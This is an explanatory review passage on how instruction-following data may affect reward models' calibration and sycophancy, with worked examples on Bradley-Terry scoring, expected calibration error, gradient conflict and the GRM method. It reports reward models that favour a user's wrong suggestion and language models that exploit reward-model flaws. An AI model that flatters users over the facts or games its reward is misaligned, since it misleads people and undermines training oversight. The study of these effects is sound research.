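# How instruction-following data changes what a reward model rewards

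## Reward models, instruction-following data and the two suspected harms

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect these choices as preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a label that marks the preferred answer. A reward model trained on this data can score new answers far faster than people could.

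The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists data filtering and best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, a language model can learn undesirable behaviour from the reward model's flaws, as *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) explains.

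Many developers also use instruction-following data, which pairs each prompt with one good answer to imitate and includes no comparisons. This could plausibly harm the reward model in two ways. It might spoil the model's calibration, so that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Training on demonstrations changes the same weights that produce the scores, and nothing in that training ties the size of a score to the chance of being right. It might also make the model sycophantic, so that it favours answers that agree with the user over correct ones. A model trained extensively to do what users ask could end up giving high scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake.

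### From preference data to a score

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the standard recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to reproduce given answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a prompt $x$ and a given answer $y$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

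where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. The developers then add a linear output layer on top of the model's final internal representation. This layer produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, and the result is a scalar reward model.

Human labels say only which answer is better, never by how much, so training needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ as

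$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

If $A$ scores 1.5 points more than $B$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. A gap of zero means 50%. Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice:

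$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{worse}}))}}.$$

With a gap of 1.5, the loss on that pair is about 0.20 if the gap is in the right direction and about 1.70 if it is in the wrong one, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Widening a correct gap from 1.5 to 3 cuts the loss from about 0.20 to 0.05. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this mechanism in ordinary classifiers, where a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. A reward model can therefore become overconfident without training on any demonstrations, and any harm from instruction data would be in addition to that.

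### Judges that answer in text

A judge is a reward model that gives its verdict in generated text. Mahan and colleagues built one that takes a question and two answers as input and generates a token that names the winner. A variant writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Because a judge produces no score gap, developers can measure its confidence by the probability of the verdict token, or by sampling many verdicts and counting the votes.

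One example shows the difference training can make. The user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark"; the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge chose the shorter answer because the user had asked for two. A language model prompted to judge the same pair without that training assessed general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and called the longer list more comprehensive.

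In 2024 tests on held-out preference data, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model agreed with the labels 52.25% of the time when it named a winner directly, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first. The best trained judges reached 73 to 74%, about the same as a scalar reward model. Neither type of model has displaced the other since. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1%, ahead of two much larger judges at 82.1% and 80.5%. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still tests its new judge against both scalar and generative rivals.

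Mahan and colleagues trained their simplest judge by applying the SFT loss to the verdict token. So for a judge, "preference-only training" describes the data and not the loss. A judge can learn from both preference data and demonstrations through the same loss and output layer, whereas a scalar reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss for preference data and the SFT loss for demonstrations, with a different output layer for each. A finding about one type of model may therefore not apply to the other.

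### Three ways to bring in instruction data

**An instruction-tuned starting checkpoint.** The starting checkpoint is the language model from which reward-model training begins. In the standard recipe it has already been through SFT, so instruction data shapes the reward model before preference training begins. Developers do this because the skills seem to transfer. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, which share a base model, and concluded that abilities gained in post-training appear to carry over. Reward models that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at mathematics, beat models ten times their size on the benchmark's mathematics questions. Developers whose language model has been through SFT also have a practical reason to build the reward model from a close relative. When the team used reward models for reinforcement learning,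 results dropped significantly if the reward model and the language model being trained came from different lineages.

Starting from an SFT model is optional. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used no such supervised stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic paper. They gave their language models a preliminary round of preference training and then trained them on human comparisons.

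**Mixed training.** Here one model trains on preference data and instruction-following data in the same run. In the simplest form the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrations count. One motive is protective: preference training can erode the general language ability that a reward model needs on unfamiliar prompts, and practice at generating text might preserve it. Another is economy, since a developer may want a single model that can both answer questions and judge answers. The risk is that the two losses pull shared weights in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict.

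**Evaluation criteria in the input.** A judge can also receive a written rule for what to reward in the case at hand, such as "the answer must name exactly two species". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary judges, which typically apply unstated criteria, and argues that explicit criteria make a judge easier to interpret and control. But such methods often need extra supervision, such as reference answers for writing the criteria (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026).

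Reward models often fail to pick the answer that follows a precise instruction, which makes the demand for written criteria easy to understand. RewardBench 2 includes a test of such instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Only one of the four answers obeys, so guessing scores 25%. The top-ranked reward model scored 66.3% on this test, compared with 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on staying on topic. The other twenty models in the same table scored between 35.0% and 61.9% on precise instructions.

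Written criteria also raise the concern that a reward model trained to follow them may treat the user's opinion as if it were the developer's rule, since both appear in the same input.

### Calibration

Guo and colleagues explain that if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. For a reward model, a prediction is a ranking of two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the confidence in that ranking.

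The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs, each with a gap of 1.5, and ranks 70 of them correctly. Its confidence is 0.82 for every pair, so they all fall into one bin, and the ECE is 0.82 − 0.70, or about 0.12. Doubling every score keeps the order of the answers in each pair, so accuracy stays at 0.70, but the gaps grow to 3 and confidence rises to about 0.95. Shrinking the gaps lowers confidence, which matches accuracy at a gap of about 0.85, where the ECE is zero.

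| Gap on every pair | Confidence | Correct rankings | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 70 of 100 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 70 of 100 | 0.12 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 70 of 100 | 0.25 |

Part of any calibration problem may therefore be just a wrong scale, which a developer can correct after training with temperature scaling. This method rescales all of a model's outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also uses it to compare models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between them. Temperature scaling would undo the damage if instruction data had only stretched the gaps between a reward model's scores, but not if the data had made the model overconfident on some kinds of prompt and underconfident on others.

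A low ECE can also mislead. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes the extreme case of a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence for every input. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is no help in separating safe predictions from doubtful ones. With pairs, ECE also depends on whether the evaluation counts each comparison in both orders, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does when comparing methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty.

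Accuracy and ECE often improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline had 69.56% accuracy and an ECE of 26.72%, while the best new model had 90.90% and 5.18%. That test compared predicted quality tiers with verified ones, so its ECE is not the pairwise kind. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect correlation between the calibration of reward models and their benchmark accuracy. Accuracy can also improve while the quality of a model's probabilities gets worse, as happened during part of the training of an image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied, when errors fell from 29% to 27%. Accuracy is therefore a fair first guess at calibration, but an experiment that reports only accuracy has not tested calibration.

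These scores matter because reinforcement learning uses them as rewards. Bai and colleagues argued that if the scores are well calibrated, a given gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new answers. They limited this claim to answers resembling the training data, and they found reward models less reliable at the high scores that reinforcement learning pushes answers toward.

A reward model's own confidence is separate from its tendency to reward confident-sounding answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model could assign perfect probabilities to ordinary pairs of answers and still train a language model to sound sure of itself. The question here concerns the reward model's own confidence.

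### Sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even when doing so conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. A reward model only assigns scores, so its sycophancy can only appear in how those scores change.

In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward model gives "Canberra" 2.0 and "Sydney" 0.5. The gap of 1.5 implies an 82% probability that the correct answer is preferred. The user then adds, "I think it's Sydney." The two answers haven't changed, but "Canberra" now gets 1.1 and "Sydney" 1.6. The gap is now −0.5 and the probability about 38%, so a language model in training would get a higher reward for repeating the user's mistake.

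The cave rate is the share of questions on which this happens, among those where the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues exclude the other questions because following the user's suggestion might be sensible when the reward model cannot identify the correct answer unaided. They also ran the test with the user suggesting the correct answer, where agreement should reach 100%. Without this second test, a reward model that penalized all agreement would look ideal.

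They call agreement with a wrong suggestion regressive sycophancy and agreement with a right one progressive sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same two words for chatbots that change an answer under pushback, but its progressive cases start from a wrong answer, so figures under the same label are not always comparable.

A cave rate misses shifts too small to change which answer scores higher. If the suggestion had cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.2, the correct answer would still have come first and the cave rate would have been the same, even though the extra reward for being right had nearly disappeared. Measuring the shift directly brings back the problem of scale, because doubling a reward model's scores also doubles the shifts.

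Preference data may also make a reward model sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that if human raters reward answers that go along with the user's premise, a reward model can learn from their comparisons that agreement is good. Sycophancy in a reward model whose training included instruction data is therefore weak evidence that the instruction data caused it.

### What a fair comparison needs

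The cleanest way to separate the effect of instruction-following data on calibration and sycophancy from that of preference data would be to train two reward models, one on preference data alone and one on the same preference data plus demonstrations. Both need the same architecture, starting checkpoint and number of passes over the same pairs, because differences in these can easily have a larger effect than the demonstrations. *RewardUQ* found that model size and starting checkpoint mattered most for its results, and Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the data sometimes helped.

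If both models start from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, the "preference-only" model has already been trained on a great deal of instruction data, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding more. Testing the effect of instruction data itself requires starting from a base model. The mixed run also trains on more text than the preference-only run. A third run, with an equal amount of ordinary prose in place of the demonstrations, would show whether the instructions matter or whether training to generate any text has the same effect.

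Besides accuracy, the experiment should report expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling, to show whether rescaling the scores is enough to fix any miscalibration. It should also report cave rates for wrong suggestions and agreement rates for right ones. These rates should be compared only on questions that both reward models rank correctly without a hint, because filtering separately for each model would test them on different questions if their accuracy differed. The experiment should repeat each run with several random seeds, since a difference of a point or two could be chance.

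As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to train such a matched pair and report both outcomes. Existing studies vary the starting checkpoint, the training mixture or the written criteria, and most measure accuracy and perhaps one of the two harms.

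## When two training objectives pull on the same weights

Mixed training can cause gradient conflict between the preference loss and the demonstration loss. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have studied this problem for years, though mostly not in reward models. They have found that gradient conflict is easy to measure but is a surprisingly poor predictor of harm.

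### One training step in numbers

The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a small number $\eta$, from the weights.

Take an invented reward model with only two shared weights, a preference gradient $g_p = (1, 0)$ and an instruction gradient $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$. Lowering the first weight reduces the preference loss but increases the instruction loss. The usual measure of such disagreement is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

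$$\cos(g_p, g_s) = \frac{g_p \cdot g_s}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_s\|} = \frac{-0.5}{1 \times 1.118} \approx -0.45.$$

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative value counts as gradient conflict.

If training moves the weights by $-\eta d$, a loss with gradient $g$ falls by about $\eta\, g \cdot d$. A step on the preference gradient alone lowers the preference loss by $\eta$. A step on the plain sum of the two gradients, $d = (0.5, 1)$, lowers it by half as much, $0.5\eta$, and also lowers the instruction loss by $0.75\eta$.

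Now suppose the developer gives the demonstrations triple weight. The step becomes $(1, 0) + 3(-0.5, 1) = (-0.5, 3)$, and the preference loss rises by $0.5\eta$. For a general weight $\lambda$, the loss falls by $(1 - 0.5\lambda)\eta$, so it rises when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The cosine between the gradients is −0.45 for every $\lambda$. Whether the preference loss rises therefore depends on the gradients' relative size as well as the angle between them.

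### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed cutting the conflicting part out of each gradient before adding them up. Their method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), does the following at every training step:

1. Compute the gradient of each loss on the shared weights separately.
2. Take the dot product of each pair of gradients. If it is zero or positive, leave them alone.
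3. If it is negative, replace each gradient $g_i$ by $g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$, which removes the part that points against the other gradient $g_j$.
4. Add the resulting gradients and hand the sum to the ordinary optimizer.

In the example the dot product is −0.5, so both gradients change:

$$g_p' = (1, 0) + \tfrac{0.5}{1.25}(-0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), \qquad g_s' = (-0.5, 1) + \tfrac{0.5}{1}(1, 0) = (0, 1).$$

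Their sum is (0.8, 1.4). The preference loss now falls by $0.8\eta$ and the instruction loss by $1.0\eta$, so PCGrad reduces both losses more than the plain sum does. Part of that gain comes from taking a longer step (1.61 against 1.12). With steps of equal length, PCGrad lowers the preference loss slightly more than the plain sum does and the instruction loss slightly less.

Some later methods protect one objective at the other's expense. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate phone apps with a mixture of reinforcement learning and SFT. It projects only the SFT gradient, and only when that gradient's cosine with the reinforcement-learning gradient is negative. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trains a text-classification system, goes further and drops the SFT loss on every step where the two gradients conflict. In the table below, the preference gradient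 is the protected one.

| Update | Step $d$ | Fall in preference loss (× η) | Fall in instruction loss (× η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Triple weight on instructions | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 (rises) | 3.25 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Project the instruction gradient only | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Drop the instruction gradient | (1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.5 (rises) |

The PCGrad step (0.8, 1.4) equals $1.5\,g_p + 1.4\,g_s$. With two losses, PCGrad always produces a weighted sum of the original gradients with positive weights, so a developer could get the same update on any single step by choosing those weights. With triple weight on the instructions, PCGrad gives (0.8, 3.4), which is $2.5\,g_p + 3.4\,g_s$. The preference loss falls again, but only because PCGrad has undone most of the 3-to-1 weighting that the developer chose.

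Yu and colleagues argued that conflicting gradients do damage only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step overshoots and the loss falls less than expected from the gradient. They reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

### A tuned weighted sum does about as well

Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on gains of this kind. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared PCGrad and several rival methods with a plain sum of losses in the same pipeline (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum once it had ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout. They suggest that the specialized methods may work partly by limiting overfitting.

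Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, a pair they chose because they expected strong interference. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages. PCGrad and competing methods achieved only trade-offs already on that curve. In most runs, the task weights these methods chose barely changed during training.

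With French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on held-out text. The specialized methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues attributed some earlier reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. In their own tests, changing which three learning rates they tried affected results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

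When training mixes two languages, improving performance in one can still worsen it in the other, even with a tuned weighted sum of their losses. Gradient surgery did not improve this tradeoff.

Later work has partly reopened the question of whether gradient surgery helps. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the surgery to each module of the network separately. In models trained on mathematics, chat and instruction following together, this gave a higher average score than naive mixing or surgery on the whole gradient. Working module by module can detect conflicts that the overall figure misses, because a dot product of +0.5 in one layer and −0.5 in another add up to zero. However, naive mixing is a weaker baseline than the tuned mixtures of Xin and colleagues.

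*AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 sets of task weights and found that gradients tended to be similar in size under the better ones. That fits the two-weight example, where the size of the instruction gradient determined whether the preference loss rose or fell.

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) tests the effect of conflict most directly, by removing a chosen fraction of it at every step in models that learn both to understand and to generate. Removing all the conflict between the two gradients changed the joint score by −0.002, well within the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. But the conflict had an average magnitude of only 0.005 before removal, so the result is little evidence about a mixture with a cosine of −0.45.

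### Why conflict at one step is a poor forecast

Near the end of successful joint training, the gradients of the two objectives conflict. At the minimum of $L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$ the total gradient is zero, so $g_p = -\lambda g_s$. Unless both gradients vanish, their cosine is −1. The best available compromise between the objectives can therefore produce a cosine that might alarm a developer monitoring the training.

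Models with the same training loss can also perform differently on new data. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, split a set of clothing images in half and trained a classifier on the first half, either alone or with the other half as a second task. Adding the second task improved accuracy, but adding it with scrambled labels reduced accuracy, which is an example of negative transfer, where training on one task worsens performance on another. Both effects appeared early in training, between models that had reached the same training loss, so the second task had changed what the model learned in a way that training loss did not show.

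They then took individual target tasks from a larger image benchmark and varied the tasks trained alongside each one. More gradient conflict was correlated with worse values on several measures of training progress, but had almost no correlation with final accuracy. For one target, recognizing kinds of fish, the companion tasks with the most conflict produced the best accuracy.

Training on both objectives can harm one of them even when their gradients don't conflict. Suppose the preference gradient is (1, 0) and the instruction gradient is (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, so PCGrad would change nothing. Suppose also that the preference loss curves steeply along the second weight, rising by $15w^2$ when that weight moves by $w$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the joint step moves both weights by 0.1. The preference loss falls by 0.1 because of the first weight and rises by 0.15 because of the second, a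 net increase of 0.05. The cosine doesn't reflect this increase because it is computed from gradients, which describe only the slope at the starting point.

### Transfer that helps one way and hurts the other

A more reliable approach is to train on many mixtures and measure the results, without analysing gradients. Siboni and Rostami (2026) did this in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, using 751 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of task, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining two pieces of evidence), causal explanations and critiques of a study's methods.

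Every run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the task types in the mixture. The type under test never appeared in training, so its accuracy measured pure transfer from the others. For each target type $T$ and mixture $M$, Siboni and Rostami fitted an additive model:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \neq T} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on target $T$ for mixture $M$, $\mu_T$ is a baseline, $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture contains source type $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_{S \to T}$ measures how much $S$ helps or hurts $T$. Subtracting the average coefficient for each target gives a "transfer map", in which each entry is the change in accuracy when a source replaces an average one. Because the budget is fixed, adding a source to a mixture leaves fewer examples from the others.

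On the 32-billion-parameter model, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points, or 1.9 before subtracting the averages. The effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of task types, but they had clearly opposite signs in only three.

Critiques caused the largest loss, 9.7 points on multi-hop questions, and the loss was nearly the same on the Mistral model (9.6). On the large Qwen model, which types a mixture contained explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, while a linear fit on the number of types explained 11%.

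The map also predicted how well a training mixture would work. For multi-hop questions, it selected definitions, causal explanations, fill-in-the-blank items and term matching, and left out critiques and two kinds of multiple choice. Training on this mixture gave 34% accuracy, compared with 22% for all seven available types and 20% for the untuned model. Siboni and Rostami had recorded a predicted gain of 9.9 points before training the test runs, and the actual gain averaged 11.9 points over three seeds.

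Across eight such tests, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. In two of the eight, a small predicted gain turned out to be a small loss, within the noise. Despite the gains, the selected mixtures scored 2.4 points lower on average on the other tasks.

These results have several limitations. An open answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini, and no human checked the scores. A mixture of four types also has 1,500 examples of each, compared with about 857 in a mixture of seven, so some of the gain may come from more training on the useful types. The map was similar for the two large models (a correlation of 0.88) but agreed poorly with a map from a second set of papers on cancer immunotherapy, where the training pools were also much smaller.

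Training order affected results in at least one case. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when it was trained on critiques and then definitions than when it was trained on the same examples in the reverse order. A rule for predicting such order effects from the map held for only one of five pairs of sources.

No cosine between the tasks' gradients could have predicted these results, because the results are asymmetric. A small step on task A changes the loss on task B by $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, and a small step on B changes the loss on A by the same amount. At any one point in training, the first-order effect therefore has the same sign in both directions. When training on A helps B but training on B hurts A, the difference must come from something a single dot product leaves out, such as curvature, the accumulation of many steps, or the gap between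 training loss and accuracy on new questions.

### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Many recent measurements of task conflict compare SFT with reinforcement learning. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and coding. After SFT on one task at a time, average accuracy was 23.1% below the starting model's in relative terms. Most of the drop came from the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. When SFT mixed all four tasks in one run, average accuracy rose by 7.4%. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under both schedules.

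Zhu and colleagues also compared the total weight change from each task and found that SFT changed the weights over a hundred times as much as reinforcement learning did. The SFT changes for different tasks overlapped heavily, with absolute cosines from about 0.1 to 1, while those from reinforcement learning were almost perpendicular. Only some pairs of SFT changes, such as mathematics and coding, pointed in opposite directions. Yet SFT on one task lowered scores on the other three by 5.1 points on average. Zhu and colleagues treat any overlap as interference, whether the cosine is positive or negative, whereas PCGrad would correct only negative cosines.

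*Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes severe conflict between SFT and reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It cites the 44.91% of weights that moved in opposite directions under the two methods, and a "conflict ratio" between the gradients that stayed near 0.505 throughout joint training. But two unrelated sets of changes would disagree in sign on about half the weights, so 44.91% is slightly less disagreement than chance would produce. If the ratio also counts opposite signs, 0.505 is roughly what unrelated gradients would give. The difference in size is more striking. SFT's changes were about 30 times as large, so SFT would dominate a plain sum of the two even without any conflict.

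Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found the same contrast by merging models that had each trained on one task. With one merging method, SFT models lost 19% of their performance on average and models trained with reinforcement learning lost 7.1%. The size of the weight changes does not fully explain the damage, because random changes as large as those from merging did little harm to either kind of model, while the changes from another task's SFT did a lot. But merging finished models differs from training on two losses together, where each step can correct for the last. The good result that Zhu and colleagues got from mixed SFT shows that this difference can matter a lot.

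### How much of this carries over to reward models

The experiments apply most directly to a judge that learns from demonstrations and preference labels through the same SFT loss. They suggest that the effect of instruction data on such a judge will probably depend more on which demonstrations the developer adds than on how many kinds there are. Demonstrations could help judging while judging data hurts answering, or the reverse. The developer can't safely predict whether training on one task will help or hurt the other from the similarity of the tasks or the cosine between their gradients.

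These studies cannot establish the sign itself. Their closest task to judging is a ranking task in Ren and colleagues' merging experiments. Under SFT, ranking lost only 2.7% after merging, while instruction following lost 25%. This weakly suggests that the skill of comparison is fairly robust, but experiments on judges themselves are much better evidence.

Scalar reward models are a less similar case, because their preference loss behaves differently from SFT. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model already gives to the human choice. This magnitude is 0.50 at a gap of zero, 0.18 at a gap of 1.5 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. As the model learns to rank its training pairs, the preference gradient shrinks, but the demonstration gradient may not. A fixed $\lambda$ can therefore be harmless at first and later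 act like the triple weight in the example.

Suppose that the preference gradient is $g_p = (1, 0)$ at a gap of zero, and that only its size changes as the gap grows. At a gap of about 1.1, or 75% confidence, it has shrunk to half its original size, and the instruction gradient (−0.5, 1) cancels it on the first weight. The demonstrations then stop the gap from widening further. This leaves the training loss on preferences higher, but if the model ranks only 70% of new pairs correctly, 75% confidence is closer to its actual accuracy than the 95% that a gap of 3 implies. Gradient conflict therefore improves calibration in this invented case. If the instruction gradient pointed the other way on the first weight, the demonstrations would widen the gap and make overconfidence worse.

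Sycophancy is even harder to predict from gradients. If the preference data contains no prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the preference gradient gives no direct information about how the reward model should treat such suggestions. Training on demonstrations could then change that behaviour a lot, even if the cosine between the demonstration and preference gradients is near zero and accuracy on ordinary pairs stays the same.

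The studies in this section mostly measured task performance, and none measured a reward model's calibration or cave rate. Siboni and Rostami's method could be adapted to do so by replacing target accuracy with either measure. On the large Qwen model, they selected mixtures nearly as well with 24 training runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours, as with their full set of runs.

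## A reward model that keeps a text-generation loss

Mixed training doesn't require extra data. Preference data already contains good answers, so a reward model can learn to both reproduce and score them. Yang, Ding and colleagues built a scalar reward model this way, called the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024).

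A standard scalar reward model discards the output layer that predicts tokens and puts a new reward layer with random weights in its place. GRM keeps the text layer and adds the reward layer beside it. Both layers read the same hidden states, which are the network's final internal representation of the text. The combined loss is

$$L = (1-a)\,L_{\text{pref}} + a\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

Apart from overall scale, this is the mixed loss from earlier with $\lambda = a/(1-a)$.

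### Why a new output layer might do damage

The argument for keeping the text loss is based on a finding about image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared training a whole pretrained network with training only a new output layer. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave higher average accuracy on images like the training images (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy on images from a different source (59% versus 66%).

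They call the cause feature distortion. For example, a hypothetical model computes one internal feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by an output weight $v$. Pretraining has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so setting $v$ to 2 would be enough. But $v$ starts at zero, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

If only $v$ trains, it reaches 2 and the model is correct on every input. If all the weights train in small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ grow together and stop once their product is 2, at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Nothing in the training data changes $b_2$, so it stays at 1. The model fits its training data perfectly but outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

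A text loss could prevent this by holding $b_1$ near 1. Then $v$ would have to grow to 2, and the model would be right on the new input too, even though the text loss had used only training inputs. Kumar and colleagues found a simpler remedy, training the new layer first and the whole network afterwards. In their experiments, this did 10% better on unfamiliar images than training everything at once. Yang and colleagues did not include this remedy among their baselines, so their results don't show whether a reward model needs the text loss to avoid distortion.

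### The three text losses

Yang and colleagues derived their text losses by asking for a reward model that stays accurate when a language model is trying to exploit it:

$$\min_\theta \Bigl\{ L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \bigl( \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the exploiting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best exploiter has a known formula, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, so the derivation can replace rewards with probabilities. Part of the preference loss then becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The exploitation term becomes an SFT loss if the preferred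 answers have an average reward of zero.

GRM then departs from the derivation by using the separate text layer instead of the formula that ties $\pi^*$ to the reward. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but can't guarantee that GRM resists exploitation.

One variant of GRM uses the DPO loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Another uses the same loss without the frozen copy, to save memory. The SFT variant ignores the rejected answer:

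$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \beta = 0.1,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an answer with a total log-probability of −100, this loss is about 10, a tenth of the ordinary SFT loss. The default weight was $a = 0.01$, so such an answer adds about 0.1 to the total, compared with 0.69 from the preference loss on a pair with a score gap of zero. With a linear reward layer in place of the default one, which has an extra hidden layer, $a = 0.001$ worked better.

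### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The main experiments started from gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, and used 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. A smaller experiment used 8,000. The team tested accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers. For the frozen model in the table, the team trained only the reward layer.

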